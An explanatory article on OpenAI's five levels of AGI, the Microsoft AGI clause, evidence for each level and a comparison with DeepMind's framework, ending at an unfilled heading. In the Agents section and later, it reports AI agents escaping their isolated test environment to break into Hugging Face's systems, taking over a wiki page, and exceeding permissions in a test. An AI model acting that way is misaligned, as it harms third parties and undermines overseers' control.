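# OpenAI's five levels of AGI, from chatbots to organizations

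## What are the five levels, and where did they come from?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a scale of five levels to track its progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The levels are Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations. They run from software that can hold a conversation to software that can do the work of a whole organization. OpenAI showed the scale to its staff in July 2024, and the news agency Bloomberg reported it two days later. A paper meant to describe the scale in detail never appeared.

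AGI is a loose term for AI with broad ability at roughly the human level or above, unlike a program that can only play chess. OpenAI's charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018, defines it more narrowly as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems would have to work largely without direction and do better than people, not just equally well, at most of the work that people pay for. A machine that was brilliant at mathematics and useless elsewhere would not count. The charter doesn't specify which humans set the standard (average workers or the best ones) or who would do the measuring. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention autonomy or economic value.

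OpenAI promises in its charter that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. To keep this promise, OpenAI needs some way to judge how close the field is to AGI.

### The July 2024 report

OpenAI's leaders presented the scale at an all-hands meeting on Tuesday 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg broke the story on Thursday 11 July, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Bloomberg Law ran the story as *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024), and TechCentral, a South African technology site, reprinted it. Executives and other senior leaders at OpenAI had put the levels together and considered them a work in progress. They planned to show the scale to investors and others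 outside the company, collect comments from employees, investors and the board, and perhaps adjust the levels over time. Google DeepMind's researchers had proposed their own five-tier ranking in November 2023, in a research paper whose definitions outsiders could scrutinize. OpenAI's scale reached the public through a spokesman and a chart that looked leaked, so its rough wording is unsurprising.

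The executives told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2, which the company later claimed to have reached. At the same meeting, they demonstrated a research project built on GPT-4 that they believed showed new skills approaching human reasoning. Bloomberg's account of the demonstration came from a person who was not authorised to speak to the press. The spokesman said only that OpenAI is always testing new capabilities internally.

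Bloomberg's report contained two sets of wordings for the levels. One is in the article's text, and the other comes from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* listed the document's definitions the following week.

| Level | OpenAI's chart, as Axios lists it | Bloomberg's text, as TechCentral reprinted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can interact in conversational language with people |
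| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Systems that can spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with new innovations |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | AI that can do the work of an organization |

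The wordings agree at the two ends of the scale but differ in the middle, where Levels 3 and 4 each have a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading of Level 3, a program that fills in a web form and presses "submit" qualifies, since it has taken an action. On the strong reading, it has to keep going for days, which means recovering from its own mistakes and remembering what it was asked to do. On the weak reading of Level 4, a chatbot that points a chemist to a useful article qualifies, since it has aided in invention. On the strong reading, it has to come up with the innovation itself.

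For Level 2, it is less clear which wording is harder to satisfy. Bloomberg's text makes the comparison with someone who has a doctorate, but only on basic tasks and without tools. The chart's wording, "human-level problem-solving," has no such restrictions. Taken literally, it covers every sort of problem that people solve, including those they solve with a computer, a library and a few colleagues, which makes it more demanding than Bloomberg's version. It is less demanding if it just means being about as good as an ordinary person at a puzzle.

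These differences decide most arguments over whether OpenAI has reached a level. People can cite the same report and choose the reading that suits their case. To show fast progress on Level 3, they can use the weak reading and point to any system that operates a web browser. To deny it, they can use the strong reading and ask for a system that works unattended for several days. The weak readings are better sourced because they come from OpenAI's own chart, whereas the strong ones are a journalist's account of what OpenAI said. But the strong readings include details that can be checked, such as a number of days.

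Even "several days" is ambiguous, because it could refer to how long the software runs or to how much work it gets through, and for a machine these can differ greatly. A literal test of running time would pass an agent that repeated a trivial task for four days and fail one that did a week's worth of a person's work in forty minutes. Neither wording includes a success rate. Axios raised a similar complaint at the time, that the companies might only be replacing one set of vague terms with another, since "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI itself.

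### The draft paper

OpenAI tried to define these terms in a research paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", WIRED reported in June 2025. The version WIRED saw was dated September 2024, about two months after the all-hands meeting.

The definitions in the draft differ from those of July. In July, Level 1 described a form of interaction (the software converses) and Level 2 a kind of thinking (it solves problems). The draft defines both levels by how much useful work a system can do, and measures Level 2 work by how long it would take a person. A Level 1 system has fluent language and a beginner's competence at a wide range of tasks. A Level 2 system can do more sophisticated tasks, including some that would take a trained expert an hour.

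By the autumn of 2024 there were three descriptions of a Reasoner, only two of them public, so a system could be at Level 2 on one definition and below it on another. For example, a model might solve hard physics problems from memory but be unable to reliably put together a ten-page briefing from a folder of documents. It might well equal a physicist with a doctorate and no tools, which is the test in Bloomberg's text. It would do badly on the draft's test if the hour of expert work consisted of reading, checking and formatting. A program that is good at office work but poor at physics could have the opposite results.

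In the draft, OpenAI's researchers also predicted how more capable systems would affect society. They did not define AGI. They argued that the term is too vague and too binary, and preferred to describe a spectrum of capabilities.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI never published the paper. Some of WIRED's sources blamed the company's negotiations with Microsoft, its largest backer. Another said the paper fell short of OpenAI's technical standards. OpenAI denied holding the paper back to protect the partnership, and described the five levels as an early attempt to classify stages of AI.

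### The AGI clause

A paper about definitions could matter to Microsoft because of a term in its contract with OpenAI. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that when Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI spoke of licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. In a public description of its structure, OpenAI said that its board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that such a system would be excluded from the licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019, when industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy.

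By October 2025 Microsoft had put over $13 billion into OpenAI. It reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely based on one high-performing model, according to *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025).

The contract did have its own definition, though a strange one. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an agreement the two companies had made the year before. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This definition tests earning power and doesn't mention reasoning, agents or any other level of the scale. It also fits awkwardly with Nolan's statement that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Perhaps the board made the decision and the profit figure limited how it could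 decide, but the agreement is not public.

The explanation that involves Microsoft is at least plausible. A paper under OpenAI's name that called AGI too vague to define would have been awkward if the board later announced that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted it. The timing also fits. Nolan describes the talks that ended in October 2025 as nearly a year long, so they began within a few months of the September draft. This doesn't prove that anyone stopped the paper for that reason. The complaint about technical standards is also believable, because a reviewer who read the wording that WIRED reported would want to know which tasks, which expert, and how often the system has to succeed. The two explanations may both be true, since a paper with doubtful definitions is easier to shelve when it is also inconvenient.

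The clause itself changed twice in the following two years. Under the agreement of 28 October 2025, as OpenAI (2025) described it, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and would now include models built after AGI. This took away most of what OpenAI could have gained by declaring early. Several things still depended on the panel's verdict or on AGI's arrival:

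- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel's verification or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its cloud service Azure's exclusive right to offer access to the models through a programming interface, would continue until AGI.

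A week later, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that the companies had published no definition of AGI, no criteria for the panel and no names of its members. The five levels would have been an obvious starting point, but neither company mentioned them when announcing the deal.

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that nothing had changed, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April, both companies announced an amended agreement in nearly identical words. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, and both companies describe them as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress"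 (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026).

Willison takes those words to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and he notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. This seems right for the payments, which now end on a date or at a cap, whatever OpenAI builds. The inference is weaker for the research methods, which Microsoft could have lost under the 2025 agreement as soon as the panel confirmed AGI. In April, neither company mentioned the research methods, the panel, or AGI. Part of the old clause may survive in the unpublished contract text, but if so, it covers much less than it used to.

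### A scale without AGI on it

The day after Bloomberg's report, the Fortune journalist Sharon Goldman (2024) objected in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that the scale is meant to track progress towards AGI but does not include it. She asked whether AGI is Level 5, when software can do the work of an organization, Level 4, if the invention that the AI aids is a cure for cancer, or an unannounced Level 6. She raised the same problem with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which OpenAI also talks about but does not place on the scale. She concluded that outsiders cannot know how close Level 2 is to AGI, and that this "may be exactly the point". She suggested that by claiming to be on the verge of Level 2, OpenAI could avoid looking either behind its rivals or alarmingly far ahead, while its board stayed free to announce AGI whenever it chose. She quoted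 the Microsoft exclusion to show why that freedom mattered.

The press coverage supports her point about the confusion. Bloomberg's article described Agents as the third tier "on the way to AGI", which puts AGI at a higher tier or beyond the top one. Axios described the same scale as five levels *of* AGI, which would make ChatGPT a low-grade example of AGI.

The draft paper contains a reply of sorts to her, although OpenAI's researchers did not write it as one. If AGI is a vague term, marking it on the scale would make the scale vague too. The term is also binary, while abilities improve gradually and unevenly, so any single threshold for AGI would be arbitrary. On this view, the scale's main merit is that it leaves AGI out, which lets people describe what a system does without settling whether it counts as AGI.

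This is sound as a point about measurement, and the charter's definition illustrates it. An AI that did the work of an organization would presumably satisfy that definition, if the organization were typical and the AI did the work better than its staff. But a system might satisfy the definition earlier, by outperforming people at most individual jobs while still being poor at running a company. A system might also reach Level 4 without coming close to the definition, if its inventions were all in one field. The charter's requirement of high autonomy has no clear counterpart on the scale either. Axios remarked that no level refers to AI acting on its own initiative, and even the agent that works for several days does so on a user's behalf. So there is no natural place to mark "AGI" between two levels, and the draft was right not to force one.

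This works less well as a defence of OpenAI. The company had made AGI the object of its mission, the trigger for its promise to stop competing, and a term in a contract worth billions. Having tied obligations to the word, OpenAI cannot simply drop it for being too vague, as a researcher could. It still owes people an explanation of when those obligations take effect, which the five levels do not provide. The April 2026 amendment largely removed the commercial part of this problem, but the rest remains. In *Our principles*, published the day before the amendment, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), repeated that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define AGI.

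## Which levels have OpenAI's systems reached?

OpenAI placed its systems at Level 1 in July 2024, Level 2 that October and the start of Level 3 in January 2025. A search found no statement by the company that it has reached Level 4 or 5. In September 2026 it announced two further milestones, an automated research intern and the "AGI era", but did not connect either to a level.

### Chatbots and Reasoners

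It is undisputed that OpenAI's systems have reached Level 1. ChatGPT has held conversations with the public since November 2022, and neither wording of the level requires more than that. According to the 311 Institute, OpenAI posted on X on 23 July 2024, two weeks after the all-hands meeting, that it was developing levels to categorise and track AI progress.

OpenAI claimed to have reached Level 2 with o1, its first reasoning model, which it released in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Asked at DevDay, OpenAI's conference for developers, how close the company was to AGI, Altman replied that the word had become overloaded and that OpenAI was trying to stop using it so generally. He then went through the five levels and said that OpenAI had "clearly got to level two" with o1. He added that the model still didn't feel like AGI to him in a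 few important ways, and that the next step was to make it more like an agent. A video commentary from the same week, *OpenAI: ‘We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning’* (2024), includes the recording.

The commentator thought the claim bold but not outrageous, and the evidence he collected was mixed. A mathematics professor reported that o1-mini, a smaller version of the model, had taken 43 seconds to find a new and correct proof, more elegant than the human one. But o1-preview scored only 7.7% on SciCode, a benchmark of 80 research problems to be solved by writing code. Some of those problems draw on Nobel Prize-winning work, and the commentator reasonably thought them a better test of Level 4 than of Level 2. As a rough test of his own, he said it had become easier to devise a reasoning problem that o1 solves and an educated adult fails than one that the adult solves and o1 fails. However,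 people still beat the models on Simple Bench, a benchmark he had built himself.

So "clearly" was fair for only one wording. o1 probably matched someone with a doctorate but no tools on basic problems, which is the standard in Bloomberg's text. It fell short of the chart's "human-level problem-solving", which taken literally also covers the puzzles in Simple Bench. One proof in 43 seconds might pass the draft paper's test, since the draft required only "some" tasks that take an expert an hour.

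### Agents

OpenAI launched its first agent, Operator, on 23 January 2025. Operator used a web browser much as a person does, taking a screenshot, choosing a next step, clicking or typing, and then taking another screenshot to check what had changed. At the end of the launch broadcast, Altman claimed only that OpenAI had started on Level 3, calling Operator "the beginning of our step into Agents Level 3", according to the transcript in GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator* (2025).

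In the demonstration, a member of the team asked Operator to book a table for two at seven o'clock. It found nothing at seven, offered 7.45 and waited for him to agree. By then the table had gone, so it looked for another. The underlying model also did worse than people on two tests of computer use. It scored 38.1% on OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary operating systems, against 72.4% for people, and 58.1% on WebArena, a similar test on websites.

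Operator met the weak reading of Level 3 at launch, because booking a table is an action, but it fell far short of the strong reading. In July 2025 OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT under the name ChatGPT agent. OpenAI announced the change in a note added to *Introducing Operator* (2025), which does not mention the levels.

Tasks then grew longer. By May 2026, 80.6% of a sample of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had made at least one request that OpenAI estimated would take a person more than half an hour. This shows how widely people were handing over real work. It provides little evidence about the strong reading, because half an hour is much shorter than several days and the figure doesn't measure how good the results were.

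### The automated research intern

The best evidence on the strong reading of Level 3 comes from OpenAI's study of its own researchers, published on 6 September 2026. Bellan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* that Altman had said in October 2025 that the company was on course for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal. It defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

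Unlike Bloomberg's "several days", this definition clearly counts work and not running time. But the study's most quoted figure measures running time. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. A researcher who ran three agents at once from nine to five would produce nearly the same figure, though no agent would have worked for longer than a day.

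Researchers' working habits at OpenAI had changed greatly. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Fewer people were asking for help in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team had stopped holding help sessions. But OpenAI warns in the study that such figures are hard to interpret. For example, experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

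The success figures are more informative. An AI classifier estimated how long each of the researchers' requests would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Even so, someone had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, which are much shorter than the "few days" in the definition. An intervention could be anything from a one-line correction to a rescue, so the figure doesn't show that the agents were failing.

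Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The wording may also have softened. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the target as an "autonomous AI research intern", whereas the September definition has the intern working "under human direction", though "autonomous" may have been only the journalist's summary. In OpenAI's favour, it published the unflattering intervention figure, which a company bent on exaggerating would have left out. But outsiders cannot check the underlying data, and a different definition could have produced a different grade.

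In Bloomberg's wording, a Level 3 agent also has to act on a user's behalf, so working for days toward something the user didn't want would not make an agent a better example of Level 3. During 2026, some of OpenAI's agents were persistent and resourceful in ways nobody had asked for. In July, agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a separate incident, a group of agents took over a German wiki page, and OpenAI failed to disclose it, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when it faces a difficult or impossible task. Without the released product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did, according to OpenAI's launch page for Astra.

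OpenAI's systems have therefore met the weak reading of Level 3 since January 2025. Whether they meet the strong reading is less clear, and depends on what "several days" means. OpenAI says its systems can do several days' worth of well-defined work with a person steering, and its figures make that believable. The figures don't support the claim that its agents can reliably do such work unattended.

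### Innovators

The clearest evidence on Level 4 comes from mathematics, especially two results from October 2026 that required new ideas. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. On 26 October it announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture concerns large sets of simple equations. Each equation fixes the difference between two unknowns, in a number system that wraps round like a clock. The conjecture is that even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1% of them is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. If this is true, then for many practical optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is also NP-hard.

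Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), recounted that the AI's text first struck her as the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". The text mentioned earlier works without discussing them, and much of it was unclear to her. The proof-checking program Lean had already verified a formal version, but apparently no human yet understood the argument.

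She then spent weeks on it with Khot, other specialists and GPT-6 Astra. By the end of October she had identified what was new. In a talk abstract that appears in Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), she describes it as "a new code construction". Here, a code is a way of writing out a proposed solution at such length that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. Earlier attempts at the proof got stuck on the limitations of the two well-known codes they used, and the AI's code avoids those limitations.

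This matters for the strong reading, which requires the AI to come up with the innovation itself. A model that had only searched the literature and combined known methods would have run into the same obstacles as the specialists. Meanwhile, three computer scientists who had heard rumours of an AI proof rushed to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

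The second result concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on *n* yes-or-no variables, each involving three of them. The problem is to determine whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2^*n* steps. Cleverer methods lower the exponent to a fraction of *n*, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no method can lower it below some fixed fraction. According to Aaronson, the number of steps OpenAI's algorithm takes grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*). Since √log *n* grows without limit, though very slowly, the exponent eventually drops below every fixed fraction of *n*, so the hypothesis is false.

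Anthropic, a rival AI company, independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time and gave more detail about how much people contributed. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that an internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Somebody presumably chose the problem and started the run, so "no human input" is best taken to cover only the search for the algorithm. This is evidence about Anthropic's system, but because two companies' models reached the same kind of result within weeks, it is harder to attribute OpenAI's result to luck or hidden human help.

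These results far exceed what Level 4 requires on the weak reading, "AI that can aid in invention". They also satisfy the strong reading within mathematics and theoretical computer science, because an algorithm that researchers across a whole field had assumed could not exist is a new idea by any ordinary standard.

It is less obviously an *innovation*, if the word implies something that people can use. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates from OpenAI's own parameters that even the better of the two versions in OpenAI's paper just tries every possibility unless a problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem, so the discovery won't speed up anyone's software. It does change what computer scientists believe about hard problems. Szeider also checked the statement that OpenAI had verified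 in Lean and found it correct, for a somewhat weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable place to test a machine's inventiveness. In both cases people had already stated the question precisely and agreed that it was important. A model could try thousands of ideas without buying materials or waiting for an experiment, and a program could check the final proof line by line. The October proofs don't test whether a model could work out which problem is worth solving, run slow and expensive trials, or persuade people to use the result, all of which the inventor of a battery or a drug has to do.

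The evidence from other fields is thinner. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported record scores on tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics, and showed the model laying out a circuit board, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. These are signs of skill, but they don't show that the model can invent things. OpenAI's study of its own researchers is more informative, because the company uses its agents heavily in AI research. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue. In AI research, the agents meet the weak reading of Level 4, but the study doesn't show that they meet the strong one.

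### Organizations

Level 5 is hard to assess because "the work of an organization" is ambiguous. It could mean producing what an organization produces, such as software or an audit, or it could mean running the organization, which includes deciding what to produce, raising money, dealing with customers and regulators, and continuing for years after the first plan has failed.

According to an essay in Nepal News on the history of the firm, firms succeeded because they dealt with four constraints: scarce information, the high cost of making deals in a market, the need for supervision, and the need to pool capital. A team of agents might handle the first two well, since software can share information almost instantly and doesn't negotiate wages. Supervision is harder, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. To pool capital, an organisation needs investors who trust it with their money and someone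 who is legally responsible if it loses the money.

The largest agent teams so far have done work on the scale of an organisation's, but people ran the organisations they worked in. Axiom Math (2026) announced in October, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that dozens of agents had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof is about 15,000 pages long. The job took 24 days, and the company's staff directed it.

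People did less in a project at Anthropic, where Claude found a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. An employee who was not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. The employee, who mostly just offered encouragement, asked it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work.

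That is a small hierarchy with a manager, a division of labour and internal review, and it ran for a day and a half with almost no human involvement. But someone else set its goal and paid for its computing, and when the task ended it had no customers to keep or next project to choose. Axiom's team ran for much longer, but with Axiom's staff in charge. Both cases are good evidence that AI can do as much of one kind of work as a large organisation, but they don't show AI running an organisation.

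OpenAI's plans come closest to Level 5 in research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described the aim as "a whole research lab in a data center", according to Heaven. Its commercial plans are more conventional. In April 2026 OpenAI described its enterprise product, Frontier, as a layer that governs all of a company's agents, alongside an application that employees use to get things done, so the customer would still be a company with human staff.

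### The "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but now thought it had come bit by bit. He found it reasonable for people to call Astra the first AGI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

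Brockman returned to the term "AGI" and did not name a level. Two years earlier, Altman had answered a question about AGI by turning to the levels, because the term had become too vague. Brockman's claim is a large one by the standard of OpenAI's charter, partly because the charter requires high autonomy. Three days after he made it, OpenAI published the study in which people had stepped in during most of the successful longer tasks. Those figures end in July, before Astra's release, so they don't refute him, but OpenAI offered no comparable measurement for Astra that would support him.

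Much of the argument that followed was about one test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that OpenAI had declared the AGI era because of a 99.9% score, when the same model scored 62.7% under the test-makers' standard conditions. In Forlini's account, Brockman tied the remark to Astra's ability to use a computer, not to the games. Either way, the gap between the two scores still needs explaining.

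ARC Prize, which makes the test, published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Under the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories, so Astra could build on earlier work. The standard score is better for comparing different companies' models on equal terms. The higher score, from the second harness, seems fair for judging what OpenAI's systems can do, since we wouldn't test a person by erasing most of their memory between moves. But ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games under the standard conditions.

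With the more generous harness, Astra at its highest effort setting needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of game levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on that measure. It called the result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite endings, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. ARC Prize is now working out how its next tests might measure open-ended innovation, the part of Level 4 that the mathematical proofs do not test.

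## How does the scale differ from Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"?

Google DeepMind's levels measure how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. OpenAI's level names describe the kind of work a system does, such as holding a conversation, taking actions or inventing things. Both scales have levels numbered 1 to 5, but the levels don't correspond, so a system can be at Level 2 on OpenAI's scale and Level 1 on DeepMind's.

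Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine existing ideas of AGI, including the Turing test and the definition in OpenAI's charter. They drew six principles from the comparison:

- A definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. An AGI need not be conscious or think as people do.
- It should cover both performance and generality.
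- It should require mental tasks but not physical ones. The mental tasks include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
- It should count what a system could do, even if nobody has put it to use.
- Tests should use realistic tasks that people value, even if these are hard to score automatically.
- It should mark stages on the way to AGI, not just an endpoint.

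Morris and colleagues liked the charter's focus on results and thought economic value could be a useful measure. But they doubted that it captures all of intelligence, since artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price. A system also produces economic value only once someone deploys it. An AI could have a doctor's skills and still earn nothing from them if the law barred it from practising medicine.

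### Performance and generality

Google DeepMind's framework is a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones. The examples in the grid date from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that passes tasks to people |
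| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

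The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so to be Competent at writing English, a system has to match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most mental tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the models Emerging AGI overall.

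A grid suits the subject better than a single scale because generality and level of intelligence vary independently. Musser explains this in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) with the examples of pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. OpenAI's scale has no good place for narrow superhuman systems. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but doesn't reach Level 1 because it can't hold a conversation.

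The grid also clarifies what people disagree about when they argue over whether AGI has arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language". Morris and colleagues had already considered his view and placed it at Emerging AGI. When Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. DeepMind's scale would have required them to name a level. DeepMind's own leaders aren't always so precise. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, and two colleagues introduced the DeepMind Institute with the words "As we near AGI", although the paper had already classed ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, its lowest level of AGI. They presumably meant at least Competent AGI, the level that the paper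 says best fits many earlier ideas of AGI.

### Why autonomy has its own scale

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately, from 0 to 5. At Level 0 a person does everything. At Level 1 the AI is a tool for routine sub-tasks, such as checking grammar. At Level 2 it is a consultant that does a substantial part of the work, such as summarising documents, but only when asked. At Level 3 it is a collaborator and an equal partner in setting goals. At Level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while a person gives guidance, and at Level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent.

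"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy separately from ability because a more capable system makes more autonomy possible, but people may still choose less. For example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, a driving instructor may want one that can't, because the pupil has to learn to drive. The risks also depend on both ability and autonomy. People who use a language model as a consultant may trust it too much. For fully autonomous systems, the paper lists misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and the concentration of power as risks.

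"Levels of AGI" also predicts which abilities will "unlock" each degree of autonomy. It expects a fully autonomous agent, its Level 5, to require Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence. Such an agent acts as people intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran without supervision but did neither of these things, so they don't show that the prediction was too cautious.

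### The two scales side by side

Neither company has published a conversion between the scales. The closest matches, judging by the wording, are these:

| OpenAI's level | What the name describes | Closest part of DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | A way of interacting | None, though the chatbots of 2023 were Emerging AGI |
| 2. Reasoners | A mental ability | Performance on problem-solving tasks |
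| 3. Agents | Acting on a user's behalf | Mainly autonomy |
| 4. Innovators | A kind of result | High performance in research or design |
| 5. Organizations | A role in the economy | Performance, generality and autonomy together, and perhaps deployment |

The two scales differ most clearly at OpenAI's Level 3, Agents. Suppose a company has a model that can already plan a trip and operate a browser, but only lets it answer questions in a chat window. The company then gives it a browser and permission to make bookings. Its performance rating on DeepMind's scale stays the same, because that scale rates what a system could do. On the weak reading of Level 3, the model has just become an agent. The strong reading also requires the ability to keep working for days, so Level 3 depends on both skill and permission, and a system could lack either one.

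The word "agent" means different things on the two scales. DeepMind uses it for fully autonomous AI, while OpenAI applied it to Operator, which waited for a user's request and checked back before changing the plan. Operator is roughly a "consultant", Level 2 on DeepMind's autonomy scale.

The Organizations level combines even more. An AI doing a company's work would need a wide range of skills and the freedom to use them, and in practice someone would have to let it spend money and sign contracts. OpenAI's wording is "can do the work", so an AI that nobody deploys might still qualify, though that would be hard to prove without giving it an organisation to run. Goldman pointed out in 2024 that DeepMind's scale has no such level. A superintelligence would be at the top of DeepMind's performance scale even if it were only allowed to answer questions.

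The level numbers on the two scales don't correspond closely. For example, The Decoder equated the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter with Level 5 on OpenAI's scale, whereas Morris and colleagues thought it best matched Virtuoso AGI, which is Level 4 on DeepMind's scale.

OpenAI's unpublished draft paper came closer to DeepMind's approach. Its Level 1, a beginner's competence at a wide range of tasks, resembles Emerging AGI more than it resembles "Chatbots", a label that doesn't specify competence. This is an inference from the reported wording, and it doesn't show that OpenAI borrowed the idea. The resemblance is weaker at Level 2, where the draft measured tasks by how long they take an expert, while DeepMind uses percentiles.

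### Rating o1 on both scales

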